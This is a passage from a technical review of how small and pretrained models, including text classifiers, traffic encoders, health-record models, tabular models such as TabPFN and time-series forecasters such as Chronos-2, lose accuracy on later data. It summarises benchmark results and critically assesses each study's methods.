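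For the arXiv task, models assign abstracts from 2000 to 2025 to seven subjects, three in computer science and four in physics. The 12 trained networks reach an average AUC of 97% to 98% and lose 2.7 to 3.4 points. A fall in AUC from 97.9% to 95.1% more than doubles the share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order, from 2.1% to 4.9%, though the loss looks small because the scores are near the maximum. Wild-Time also uses arXiv papers, but it has 172 subjects and gives the model only titles, and its model lost 15% of its accuracy. The amount of decay depends on what the model has to distinguish, even when the texts come from the same archive.

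A model's stability on one task is a poor predictor of its stability on another. Frozen DeBERTa is the most stable model on Amazon reviews but loses 6.5 points on arXiv, more than any other model except ELECTRA, another frozen encoder, which loses 7.3.

RoBERTa's pretraining text runs to early 2019, so a model "trained up to 2000" uses an encoder that has already learned the vocabulary of the next two decades. This look-ahead leakage affects the small text networks as well as the large encoders. The results therefore show how models decay when their labels are old but their encoder is not. Longpre and colleagues found that old labels hurt performance much more than old pretraining text does, so the results may still capture most of the decay that would occur with an older encoder.

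### Encrypted traffic

Mobile networks give priority to some services, such as video calls, but encryption hides what a connection is for, so a classifier has to infer it from the bytes of the first few packets. In *SEROA*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained encoders (ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba) and one of their own on traffic collected over about 11 months. For the time split, they trained on traffic from before 6 May 2021 and tested on the rest.

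The table gives macro-F1 scores for sorting traffic into five types of service. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each type, then averages the results over the types.

| Encoder | Fine-tuned, random split | Fine-tuned, time split | Frozen, random split | Frozen, time split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 93.9 | 74.6 | 55.1 | 50.0 |
| YaTC | 89.5 | 74.9 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| NetMamba | 90.4 | 74.5 | 23.9 | 20.8 |
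| Liu and colleagues' encoder | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 73.0 |

The three older encoders score about 90% or more when the data are split randomly and about 75% when they are split by time, a large drop given that the data cover less than a year.

The older encoders, when frozen, scored only 24% to 55% even under the random split, so time explains little of what Liu and colleagues describe as a collapse to between 20% and 50%. The encoders' features are not good enough for an output layer to work with.

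The new encoder has the same architecture as ET-BERT but different pretraining. It learns to fill in only bytes with a stable meaning, such as packet lengths. It also learns to give similar vectors to two versions of a connection that differ only in unstable fields, such as session numbers. Finally, a penalty discourages vectors that reveal when the traffic was captured. The gain on later traffic therefore comes from the pretraining task rather than a larger model. Liu and colleagues did not test a small network without pretraining, so their results cannot show whether one would decline less on later traffic.

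### When freezing an encoder helps

Fine-tuning can fit an encoder to patterns that hold only in the training period, and freezing the encoder prevents this. Freezing should help when the pretrained features contain what the task needs, when their relationship to the labels stays the same over time, and when there are too few labels to improve the features. It should hurt when the features leave out information the task needs, because no output layer can recover it.

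Only the traffic results directly compare frozen and fine-tuned encoders, because Holzinger and Colletti never fine-tune theirs. Fine-tuning gave the better score on later traffic for all four encoders. Freezing reduced the drop for the three older encoders, but their frozen scores started much lower than their fine-tuned ones. The new encoder, which had good features, dropped more when frozen (17.5 points) than when fine-tuned (12.2), so freezing does not by itself protect a model from change.

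A frozen model's slower decay is only useful if the model overtakes the fine-tuned one before the next update. Suppose a fine-tuned model starts at 90% and loses 10 points a year, while a frozen one starts at 80% and loses 3. The fine-tuned model is still ahead after one year, 80% to 77%, but behind after two, 70% to 74%. In this case, fine-tuning is better for someone who retrains every year, but a frozen encoder might be better for someone who can't retrain for several years. Results on Amazon reviews give a weak example of such a crossing. With only half a year of training data, frozen DeBERTa had a lower future error than two of the three recurrent networks (1.083 against 1.105 and 1.127), though a medium-sized transformer on RoBERTa's vectors did better than all of them, at 0.933.

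Pretraining for stability also matters more when the encoder stays frozen. In a version of the traffic task with 89 applications, Liu and colleagues removed the parts of their pretraining that compare versions of a connection and penalise clues to the date. The frozen encoder's score on later traffic fell from 67.9% to 57.3%. After fine-tuning, the encoder pretrained without those parts scored slightly higher than the one pretrained with them, 74.7% against 72.1%.

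### Pretraining and size in older text benchmarks

Two earlier studies separate the effects of pretraining and size somewhat better. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2022), Agarwal and Nenkova trained classifiers on one period at a time and tested them on all later periods. They chose tasks in which the right answer for a text does not depend on the date. The table shows the average change in score, in points, from the first period after training. A negative number means the model got worse.

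| Task | No pretraining | GloVe word vectors | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | −6.6 | −1.3 | +2.7 | +3.2 |
| Restoring capital letters | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | −0.2 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Section of a newspaper article | −5.7 | −2.7 | −4.6 | −3.7 |

The models in the first two columns use the same kind of recurrent network and differ mainly in their word vectors. Pretrained vectors cut the loss on newspaper sections by half and the loss on names by four-fifths, so pretraining can make a small model more stable too. In most of these tests, the pretraining text overlaps with the test years, which favours the pretrained models. The tweet test avoids this overlap for GloVe, which came out in 2014, because the test tweets run from 2015 to 2019.

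Older training data can be worse than newer data even when a model's score rises on later test data. RoBERTa trained on labeled tweets from 2014 scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019, but RoBERTa trained on labeled tweets from 2018 scored 80.0 on the same 2019 tweets, 2.2 points higher. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and longer tweets may have improved the later scores by making names easier to find.

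Agarwal and Nenkova also compared BERT models with 65, 110 and 340 million parameters. On names in tweets, their scores changed by an average of −0.4, +0.9 and +2.7 points respectively, so the larger models did better over time. The differences on newspaper sections were small but in the same direction, while on sentiment the smallest model improved most. These results are mostly the opposite of what Longpre and colleagues found. The larger models may have learned more about later names from pretraining text that overlaps with the test period.

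*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) compared ten language models on five Twitter tasks. Each model was trained once on earlier tweets only and once on an equally large set that included tweets from the test period. Using only earlier tweets lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points on detecting hate speech, 2.4 on finding names, 1.7 on working out what a name refers to and 0.8 on classifying topics, but did not lower them on sentiment. Scores did not consistently fall less for models whose pretraining text covered the test period. On finding names, adding labelled tweets from the test period improved these models' scores by 3.5% on average, compared with 3.8% for the other models.

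The hate speech test tweets all come from the 11 days after the training period, so the result is not a simple effect of age. The share of hateful tweets also differed between the training sets. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados made the shares equal, the average benefit of recent labels fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, so label shift may account for about two-fifths of the benefit. Equalising the shares also made the training sets with recent tweets smaller, which could have reduced the benefit. In the original test, the larger version of a model lost less than the smaller one in all three available pairs, although the difference was negligible in one.

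Verkijk, Vossen and Sommerauer (2025), in *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better*, draw a stronger conclusion about size from much older documents. The documents come from the 17th- and 18th-century archives of the Dutch East India Company, and the task is to find the words in them that refer to events. They fine-tuned six pretrained models with five random starts on each of 15 splits of the documents, 450 models in total. They also pretrained their own model on 6 GB of text from the archive, using one GPU.

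| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkijk and colleagues' model | 117 million | The archive | 0.56 |
| mBERT | 179 million | Modern, many languages | 0.50 |
| GysBERT | 110 million | Dutch, 1500 to 1950 | 0.49 |
| GysBERT-v2 | 110 million | The same, plus the archive | 0.48 |
| XLM-R | 279 million | Modern, many languages | 0.46 |
| RobBERT | 117 million | Modern Dutch | 0.45 |
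| BERTje | 109 million | Modern Dutch | 0.45 |

The main evidence against a benefit from size is that XLM-R did worse than mBERT, even though XLM-R is larger and was trained on far more text. But the two models differ in their pretraining tasks and in how they split words. Verkijk and colleagues also used one learning rate for every model, and XLM-R's scores varied the most between random starts, so different settings might have suited it better.

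RobBERT is a better comparison for the archive model, because both have 117 million parameters and the RoBERTa architecture. The archive model's F1 is 0.11 higher with less than a sixth as much pretraining text, probably because that text matches the task more closely. The match includes the archive's subjects, spelling and automatic transcription errors as well as its dates. GysBERT-v2 did no better than the original GysBERT, even though its pretraining text included the archive. Verkijk and colleagues suggest that the GysBERT models may have done worse because they ignore capital letters or because a filter removed noisy text from their pretraining data. In this archive, noisy text could include much of what a model needs to learn.

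## Health records and business tables

Hospitals, banks and retailers keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each patient or transaction and a column for each recorded fact. The usual models for such data, logistic regression and boosted decision trees, are already small. Logistic regression adds up weighted columns and converts the total into a probability. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no questions, and boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are common implementations.

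### Standard small models also age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested whether ridge regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), XGBoost and a small neural network keep their accuracy over time. They used 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and ran 20,000 trials for each pair of model and dataset. In each trial, they trained the model on one year of data, tested it some time later, and divided its squared error by its error at the time of training.

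Errors grew with the model's age in 91% of the 128 pairs. Some grew gradually, while others jumped after a long stable period. On one dataset, the neural network did well for about a year and then began to fail, while ridge regression stayed accurate. Small size alone therefore doesn't keep a model accurate as it ages, although the study included no large models for comparison.

The ratio also makes accurate models look fragile, because the same rise in error is a larger multiple of a small starting error.

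Vela and colleagues argue that drift in the data can't fully explain this ageing, partly because they chose datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted. But concept drift can occur without changing that quantity's overall level, and even steady growth can make some models inaccurate. For example, a random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the highest one it was trained on.

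Some small models still predict well on later data. In *Machine Learning Models for Mortality Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, LightGBM and logistic regression both predicted deaths among stroke patients admitted in later years with an AUC of 0.85. However, according to the paper, the database may be missing recent deaths outside hospital.

### Pretraining on hospital records

Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, compared a small model with a pretrained one on adult admissions to Stanford's hospitals. The small model is a logistic regression on yes-or-no features, such as whether a diagnosis, drug or procedure was recorded in the last 24 hours, the last week, the last month or earlier.

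The pretrained model is a transformer or a GRU that represents a patient's history as a sequence of days, each with a set of medical codes. It learns to predict the next day's codes from those of earlier days. Guo and colleagues then froze the network, used it to convert each history into 800 numbers, and trained a logistic regression on them. Their largest network has 42 million parameters, which is large only relative to the model it was compared with.

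In the main experiment, pretraining and task training both used records from 2009 to 2012, so the models could not learn from later data. The tests covered 2013 to 2016 and 2017 to 2021. On the evening of a patient's first day in hospital, the models predicted whether the patient would die there, stay at least seven days or move to intensive care. At discharge, they predicted readmission within 30 days.

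The transformer had a higher AUC than the count-based model when predicting deaths, long stays and intensive care, both in the training years and later. The table shows how many points AUC fell.

| Task | Later period | Count-based model | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | 2013–2021, average of two periods | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Move to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
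| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 4.4 | 7.3 |

The pretrained model performed better and decayed less than the count-based model in predicting long stays and intensive care, but for readmission it performed no better and decayed more. The abstract gives an average decay of 3% for the pretrained model and 7% for the count-based model, but only for tasks on which performance visibly degraded. If those tasks were long stays and intensive care, including readmission changes the averages to about 4.4% and 6.1%. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was sometimes worse for the pretrained model.

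To isolate the effect of pretraining, Guo and colleagues also trained the same architectures from scratch on each task. The pretrained transformer did as well or better on every measure except calibration for deaths and long stays in 2017 to 2021. This comparison is important because the network also has an advantage over the count-based model that doesn't depend on pretraining. Its input includes each code's broader categories, so a code for earwax blocking both ears also counts as a disorder of the external ear. Broad categories probably change less than individual codes.

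In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues increased the pretraining set from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients. The transformer improved more than the GRU did, both in the earliest years and on admissions from 2020 and 2021. But the smallest set ended in 2012 and the largest in 2019, so the larger sets also contained more recent data, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They did not vary the size of the network separately.

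They also trained a new count-based model for each later year, but only to measure how outdated the original had become, and did not compare these newer models with the old pretrained one. A hospital can easily refit a logistic regression every year, so the main experiment leaves out the most practical way to keep the small model accurate as data change.

### Larger models and other institutions

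*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) compares health-record models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with boosted trees. On six cancers and acute coronary syndrome in its American data, AUC averages 83.3% for boosted trees (LightGBM), 88.9% for a health-record model with 160 million parameters and 91.1% for the largest one. BioMedLM, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, averages only 71.9%. In these results, pretraining on health records seems to matter more than size, since making the health-record model 15 times larger adds only about two points.

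*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) uses records from two sources. MOTOR, a pretrained model, predicted many cancers better three years ahead than XGBoost did one year ahead. CEHR-GPT, another pretrained model, also led in this comparison when XGBoost received only diagnoses, but not when XGBoost also received medications, procedures and demographics. Both papers' scores show how well the models predict but not how much their performance declines over time, so they extend only half of what Guo and colleagues found.

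Developers of large models also worry about old data. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on the banking histories of 26 million customers of Revolut, a financial technology company. They limited the pretraining data to 25 months between 2023 and 2025 because older events may reflect products and behaviour that no longer exist. Even with 24 billion events, they faced the trade-off between the quantity and age of data that the theory of training windows describes.

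### Changes in patients and changes in records

A hospital record reflects both how ill the patient was and what staff did and wrote down. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test only for patients who look very ill, and 30% of those tested later need intensive care. The hospital then makes the test routine, and that share falls to 8%. A model that predicts higher risk for patients who had the test becomes less accurate, even if the hospital's patients are as ill as before.

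Records contain a lot of this kind of information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes models that used only administrative data and care-team activity from about 42.9 million hospital stays. The models had no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, yet their results came close to those published for models of the full record.

Coding systems also change. In October 2015, American hospitals switched from the ninth version of the international disease codes to the tenth. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* found that performance declined slightly over time before the switch and dropped sharply afterwards. The switch came during the later years of the Stanford study. Stanford's database maps codes to a common standard, which should reduce the effect, but some of the measured decay may still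 come from changes in coding rather than changes in patients.

Wrongly dated entries can also distort test results. If staff add a diagnosis after an admission but the database dates it to its start, a test may give the model information that nobody had at the time. *EHR2Trace* (2026) found that backdated diagnoses inflate AUC in logistic regressions that predict deaths in hospital. Such leakage could exaggerate a model's score in every year, or look like temporal shift if a hospital changes how it dates entries.

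### Industrial tables split by time

The same question about training and test dates applies to business tables. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks of tabular models. They judged that 53 could drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by time. They then assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps, for tasks such as predicting loan defaults, delivery times and house prices.

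On time splits, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9, LightGBM 3.1 and CatBoost 3.4. The best single neural network, a plain network with a richer encoding of numeric inputs, had an average rank of 3.8. ModernNCA and TabR, two networks that predict from similar rows in the training data, averaged 5.6 and 6.0, although they had beaten boosted trees on older benchmarks. Looking up similar rows is less useful if the old rows no longer resemble the new ones.

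Rubachev and colleagues also compared time splits with random splits of the same size for four of the models. XGBoost's lead over the plain networks was smaller with time splits on six of the eight datasets. They suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to shift, or that random splits may let the trees exploit similarities between rows from the same period.

The ranking depends partly on how the benchmark splits the data from before the test period. Models are trained on the oldest rows, and the newest are kept for validation, which is used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The models are therefore never trained on the rows closest to the test period. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the test period fixed and changed only this split.

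Choosing the validation rows at random improved performance by an average of 2.17%. Cai and Ye then designed a split that uses the newest rows for training and older ones for validation, which gave almost the same improvement, 2.18%. But random validation more than doubled the spread of results between runs, while the new split increased it by only 17%.

The new split improved every kind of model, by 3.5% for a plain network, 2.5% for ModernNCA and 2.1% to 2.4% for the three versions of boosted trees. With the new split, CatBoost had the best average rank, at 2.1, followed by XGBoost at 3.4 and TabM, an ensemble of networks, at 4.0. TabM had been the best model in Cai and Ye's reproduction of the original split. The ranking of trees and networks can therefore change with how recent the training rows are, even when the test rows stay the same.

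Cai and Ye also gave networks the date encoded as waves with daily, weekly, monthly and yearly periods, plus a term for the trend. This improved a plain network by 1.31%, but ModernNCA by only 0.30% and the network with richer number encoding by 0.01%. Adding the year, month, day and time as ordinary columns made performance slightly worse. None of the networks in these two studies was pretrained on other tables, so the results compare kinds of small model and don't measure the effect of pretraining.

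### How TabPFN predicts

TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables. In each one, it learns to predict hidden labels from the remaining rows. To apply it to real data, a user gives it the whole labelled training table along with the new rows, and it predicts the new labels in one pass without changing its weights. The training table serves as context, like examples in a language model's prompt.

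This procedure approximates Bayesian prediction. Write D for the training table and φ for a possible mechanism that could have generated it. The ideal prediction averages over the mechanisms, giving each one a weight that depends on how well it explains the table:

$$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,\varphi)\,p(\varphi|D)\,d\varphi$$

Suppose the artificial data come from only two equally common mechanisms. Heavily indebted borrowers default 20% of the time under the first and 60% under the second. If 5 of 10 such borrowers in the training table defaulted, the second mechanism is about 88% likely, so the predicted risk for the next such borrower is 0.12 × 0.2 + 0.88 × 0.6, or about 55%. TabPFN learns to approximate such averages over a vast range of mechanisms.

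The original TabPFN's artificial datasets come from causal models that don't change over time. A causal model is a network of variables in which, for example, income affects debt and debt affects default, with a weight on each link. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) makes some of these weights change over time. A second causal model takes the date as input and calculates how much to shift each selected weight. The weight of debt on default might be 0.5 in the first year, 0.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third. Because one model controls all the shifts, several weights can change together.

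The resulting data contain covariate shift, label shift, concept drift or a mixture, depending on which links change. The transformer trained on about 30 million of these datasets. Its input includes the period each row comes from, so it can learn to continue a trend. If the default rate for some group rises from 20% to 30% to 40% over three years, a model that ignores dates would predict about 30% for the fourth year, while one that continues the trend would predict 50%. If the rate instead falls back to 30%, the model that ignores dates would be more accurate.

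### Results on 18 datasets

Helli and colleagues tested their model on ten real and eight synthetic datasets, training on earlier periods and testing on later ones. The table shows AUC on held-out data from the training period, then on later data. All models received the dates. The last two rows of the table show neural networks trained with the two best methods from Wild-Time.

| Model | Real data | Synthetic data |
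|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.887 → 0.822 | 0.987 → 0.844 |
| Original TabPFN | 0.894 → 0.816 | 0.986 → 0.749 |
| CatBoost | 0.862 → 0.796 | 0.989 → 0.730 |
| XGBoost | 0.845 → 0.793 | 0.968 → 0.705 |
| LightGBM | 0.848 → 0.778 | 0.982 → 0.687 |
| Network, ordinary training | 0.800 → 0.719 | 0.973 → 0.650 |
| Network, averaged weights | 0.805 → 0.712 | 0.958 → 0.651 |

The abstract reports that AUC on future data rose from 0.786 for the strongest baseline to 0.832. About 93% of that gain comes from the synthetic datasets, where the shifts are stronger and easier to extrapolate. On real data, modelling drift raised AUC by 0.002, from 0.820 for the original TabPFN without dates to 0.822, which is well within the margin of error. Accuracy on real data rose more, from 71.2% to 73.6%, and the predicted probabilities were better calibrated.

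On real data, the pretrained models' main advantage over boosted trees is that they score higher overall. XGBoost's score fell by 0.052 between the two periods, less than that of either version of TabPFN, but it was lower than both in each period. The networks from Wild-Time did worst, probably because they were trained from scratch on these small datasets, whereas TabPFN was pretrained.

Training CatBoost only on the most recent period lowered its future AUC on real data from 0.796 to 0.752. With so few rows, losing the old ones hurt performance more than reducing drift helped.

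The size of a table also affects the comparison. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested newer pretrained models, including TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, on 142 datasets. On the datasets with time splits, these models trailed tuned trees and neural networks. But 57% of those datasets have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others, and pretrained models do badly on very large tables. Once the analysis controls for size, the time split has no significant effect. Several researchers on the paper work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, though they report that their models lose on large tables.

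### Updating every model each year

In *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, Campos, Rocha and colleagues predicted deaths among 67,267 kidney patients in a Brazilian registry, giving recent data to both the small and the pretrained models. For each year from 2007 to 2015, they retrained boosted trees on the preceding years and gave the pretrained models rows from those same years as context. The trees could use all the rows in a balanced training set, while the pretrained models received at most about 3,000 rows per class.

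The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. With a ten-year window, LightGBM scored 0.173, TabICL 0.165, XGBoost 0.164 and the original TabPFN 0.155. When the models could use all earlier years, XGBoost and TabPFN both scored 0.202. Ordinary pretrained models therefore had no clear advantage over tree-based models once every model was up to date.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN did much better with the ten-year window, scoring 0.249. The size of its lead is uncertain because two tables give different F1 scores for deaths in 2015, 0.212 and 0.279, apparently with the same window.

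Yearly updates also could not prevent problems with the records themselves. In 2015, an administrative change cut the records short, and the recorded death rate fell from about 10% to 4.2%. When Campos and colleagues removed all medication information from that year's test data, XGBoost's F1 score rose from 0.149 to 0.181 and the original TabPFN's rose from 0.141 to 0.201. Both models had learned to rely on medication records whose meaning had changed since earlier years.

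## Forecasting numerical series

A time series is a sequence of numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity demand, river levels or daily share returns. A pretrained forecaster is a network trained on many time series and then applied to a new one without further training. Like TabPFN, it takes recent data as input, so its forecasts can respond to change even though its weights are fixed.

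### How Chronos-2 produces a forecast

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretrained forecaster from Amazon, a transformer with 120 million parameters. The user supplies up to 8,192 past values, or about 341 days of hourly data. The model rescales these values using their own statistics, so that series of very different sizes end up on a similar scale. It then divides the history into short stretches called patches and turns each one into a vector. Attention layers combine information across the patches and, if the user supplies several related series, across those series too. The model can forecast up to 1,024 future steps at once.

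The forecast for each step is a set of quantiles. If the 0.9 quantile for tomorrow's demand is 60, the model gives a probability of 90% to a value of 60 or less. Training uses a loss for each quantile level τ, where y is the true value and q the forecast:

$$\text{loss}_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

For the 0.9 quantile, a forecast that is 10 too low has a loss of 9, and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 1. The average loss is therefore lowest when 90% of the true values fall below the forecast. Twice the average loss over all the quantiles approximates the CRPS, a common score for a whole forecast distribution, for which lower values are better.

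Chronos-2 is trained on both real series and artificial ones built from random trends, seasonal patterns and delayed effects of one series on another. Google's TimesFM-3 works in a similar way. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reports that the model has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points.

In forecasting, the actual value at each step becomes part of the next input. If a shop's sales double in June, the July forecasts start from a history that includes the doubled sales, without any retraining. The context therefore contains recent labels, which can reveal concept drift as well as changes in the inputs. By contrast, a BERT classifier fine-tuned on old Reddit posts receives one new post at a time, without information about how many comments similar posts got last week.

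Some pretrained forecasters also carry a state forward in time. TS-Arena's *Models*, which describes the entrants in a forecasting contest, lists TiRex, which uses a recurrent network with 35 million parameters, and FlowState, which uses a state-space model with about 2 million. Both are smaller than BERT.

### Models fitted to each series

The older approach fits a separate model to each series. Simple exponential smoothing is the rule that updated the average number of forum comments each week in the earlier example. With ℓ for the estimated level and y for the new value, it is

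$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1})$$

Here α, which was 0.2 in the forum example, is the weight on the new value. Suppose α = 0.3 and hourly demand jumps permanently from a steady 100 to 140. After one hour the level is 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 112, and after six it is about 135. Fitting usually chooses the α that would have given the smallest errors in the past. A long calm period can therefore produce a small α, and with α = 0.05 the level would reach only 102 after the first hour.

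A common extension also tracks a trend, which it updates from changes in its estimate of the level. If the trend was zero and the model moves it 20% of the way towards the latest change, the trend after the jump is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 per hour. The forecast for 20 hours later is then 112 + 20 × 2.4 = 160, well above the actual new level of 140, because the model treats part of a single jump as continuing growth.

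ARIMA models predict the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, often after converting the series into changes from one step to the next. Small neural networks such as N-HiTS learn a more flexible rule from the same history. The fitted parameters of both can go out of date, but every forecast still uses the latest values. Comparing Chronos-2 with ARIMA therefore means comparing two models that both use recent data, unlike comparing BERT with the dynamic topic model.

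### Regular change and structural breaks

Trends and seasons are regular changes, and a forecaster can continue them if its context contains enough of the pattern. A model that receives 200 days of sales, for example, can't find a yearly season in them. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on artificial series made of sine waves, with a context of 512 steps. On waves whose full cycle was visible, TiRex had a mean absolute error of 0.11 when forecasting 128 steps and 0.37 when forecasting 512. On irregular waves whose cycles were only partly visible, the errors were 1.1 and 3.3. The two kinds of waves may also differ in height, so their errors aren't strictly comparable.

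The data before a structural break, a sudden change such as the closure of a factory, may give no sign of it. Even the first value after the break is ambiguous, since a reading of 140 after a long run near 100 could be a new level or a one-hour outlier. More observations show which it is, and a pretrained forecaster that has learned from many jumps could then move to the new level faster than a smoothing rule with a small α.

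*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou et al., 2026) shows forecasts that missed sudden changes. When the flow of the Potomac River fell quickly, all the highlighted forecasts stayed too high. When air pollution rose sharply, four pretrained forecasters captured the later upward trend but underestimated the initial rise, while ARIMA stayed near the old level. The river's flow fell after the forecasts began, so the context contained nothing to react to, although the paper describes these forecasts as reacting too slowly. A fairer test of adaptation would measure how quickly the next forecasts improved.

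Some breaks are known in advance, such as a shop's planned promotions in Jain and Sen's example. If the user supplies the dates of past and future promotions, TimesFM-3 can estimate their effect from the history and raise its forecast by about 20% on the planned days. Forecasters call such additional series covariates.

### Static benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 on fev-bench, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, with statistical models, boosted trees and neural networks trained for each task. They measured skill as the average percentage reduction in error relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. Chronos-2 scored 11.8 percentage points higher than CatBoost, the best of the models trained for each task, and 5.2 points higher than TimesFM-2.5, the next-best pretrained model.

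Sharing information across related series and covariates accounts for 4.1 points of Chronos-2's skill. Without this sharing, its lead would be about 7.7 points over CatBoost and only about 1 point over TimesFM-2.5. Chronos-2 and fev-bench have some developers in common, so results from other groups are a useful check. Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 now ranks first among pretrained forecasters on fev-bench, on GIFT-Eval (97 tasks, mostly with single series) and on a third benchmark, TIME. They compare it only with other pretrained models, so their results don't show how far it is ahead of fitted ones.

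In *TempusBench*, Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier benchmarks were unfair to fitted models because they lacked a consistent way to tune them. They collected 73 new datasets and compared 53 models, tuning each fitted model by testing it on successive periods of past data. The table shows how often, in percent, a model had a lower mean absolute error than its rivals.

| Model | Kind | Single series | With covariates |
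|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | pretrained | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | pretrained | 73.3 | 65.3 |
| Chronos-2 | pretrained | 66.8 | 79.1 |
| TabPFN-TS | pretrained | 62.6 | 82.0 |
| N-HiTS | fitted network | 56.2 | 7.5 |
| ARIMA | fitted | 43.2 | 58.9 |
| Exponential smoothing | fitted | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Prophet | fitted | 35.4 | 64.3 |
| Time-MoE, 200 million parameters | pretrained | 35.5 | 33.2 |
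| Sundial | pretrained | 3.1 | 1.9 |

On single series, the best pretrained forecasters kept a clear lead over tuned models, but ARIMA and exponential smoothing both had higher win rates than Time-MoE, which is also pretrained. The order changed on series with covariates. There, Prophet, Meta's tool for adding up a trend, seasons and the effects of other variables, came within a point of TimesFM-2.5. It was ahead on root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, at 69.9% to 62.4%. Prophet probably gained from the covariates, since TimesFM-2.5 can use only the history of the series itself. Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, which also accept covariates, stayed well ahead of Prophet.

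Some of these figures look like the result of faults in the set-up. Sundial won only 3.1% of its comparisons here but was competitive in two live contests described below, and N-HiTS's win rate is unlikely to fall from 56.2% to 7.5% just because covariates are available. Win rates also don't measure the margin, so a model that is 1% better on most series gets the same credit as one that halves the error.

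### Tests on data from after a model's release

Old benchmark data may already be in a model's pretraining corpus, so several groups now test forecasts on data from after the model's release. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that accepts forecasts only before the values exist. Its first results come from a replay of 2025 in which each model entered on its release date, using 186 series of electricity prices, generation and consumption. The measure is MASE, the forecast's mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast. TiRex had the lowest MASE, at 0.68, and Chronos-2 was next among the leading models, at 0.73. Repeating the previous season's values scored 0.98. All the baselines were simple rules like this one, so the replay can't show whether a fitted ARIMA model would have done as well. Because the models entered on different dates, some averages also cover different months.

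Model size made almost no difference in one comparison where the dates matched. Over the same 5,090 rounds, the smallest version of Chronos-Bolt, an earlier Amazon model, had a MASE of 0.722 with about 9 million parameters, and the largest had a MASE of 0.723 with about 205 million.

*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) is a live benchmark that tests both pretrained forecasters and fitted statistical models on activity from the software site GitHub. It covers 400 popular projects and counts events such as new issues and code updates. In results up to 12 February 2026, pretrained forecasters took the top four places. The benchmark divides each error by that of a model that always predicts zero. The median ratio was 0.61 for TimesFM-2.5 and 0.76 to 0.79 for the other three pretrained models, compared with 1.27 for the seasonal naive forecast, 2.80 for exponential smoothing and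 3.16 for ARIMA.

A ratio above 1 means that predicting no activity would have scored better. On CRPS, even TimesFM-2.5 had a median ratio of 1.06. Many of the series are probably zero most of the time, which suits neither ARIMA nor exponential smoothing, so the pretrained models may not lead by as much on series such as electricity demand.

Wen and colleagues ran a broader live test in June 2026 on ten datasets, including weather, river levels, cryptocurrency prices and Wikipedia visits. The table shows the average rank among 12 models, where 1 is best. Root mean squared error scores a single forecast value, and CRPS scores the whole forecast distribution.

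| Model | Rank on root mean squared error | Rank on CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 3.15 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.00 | 9.45 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

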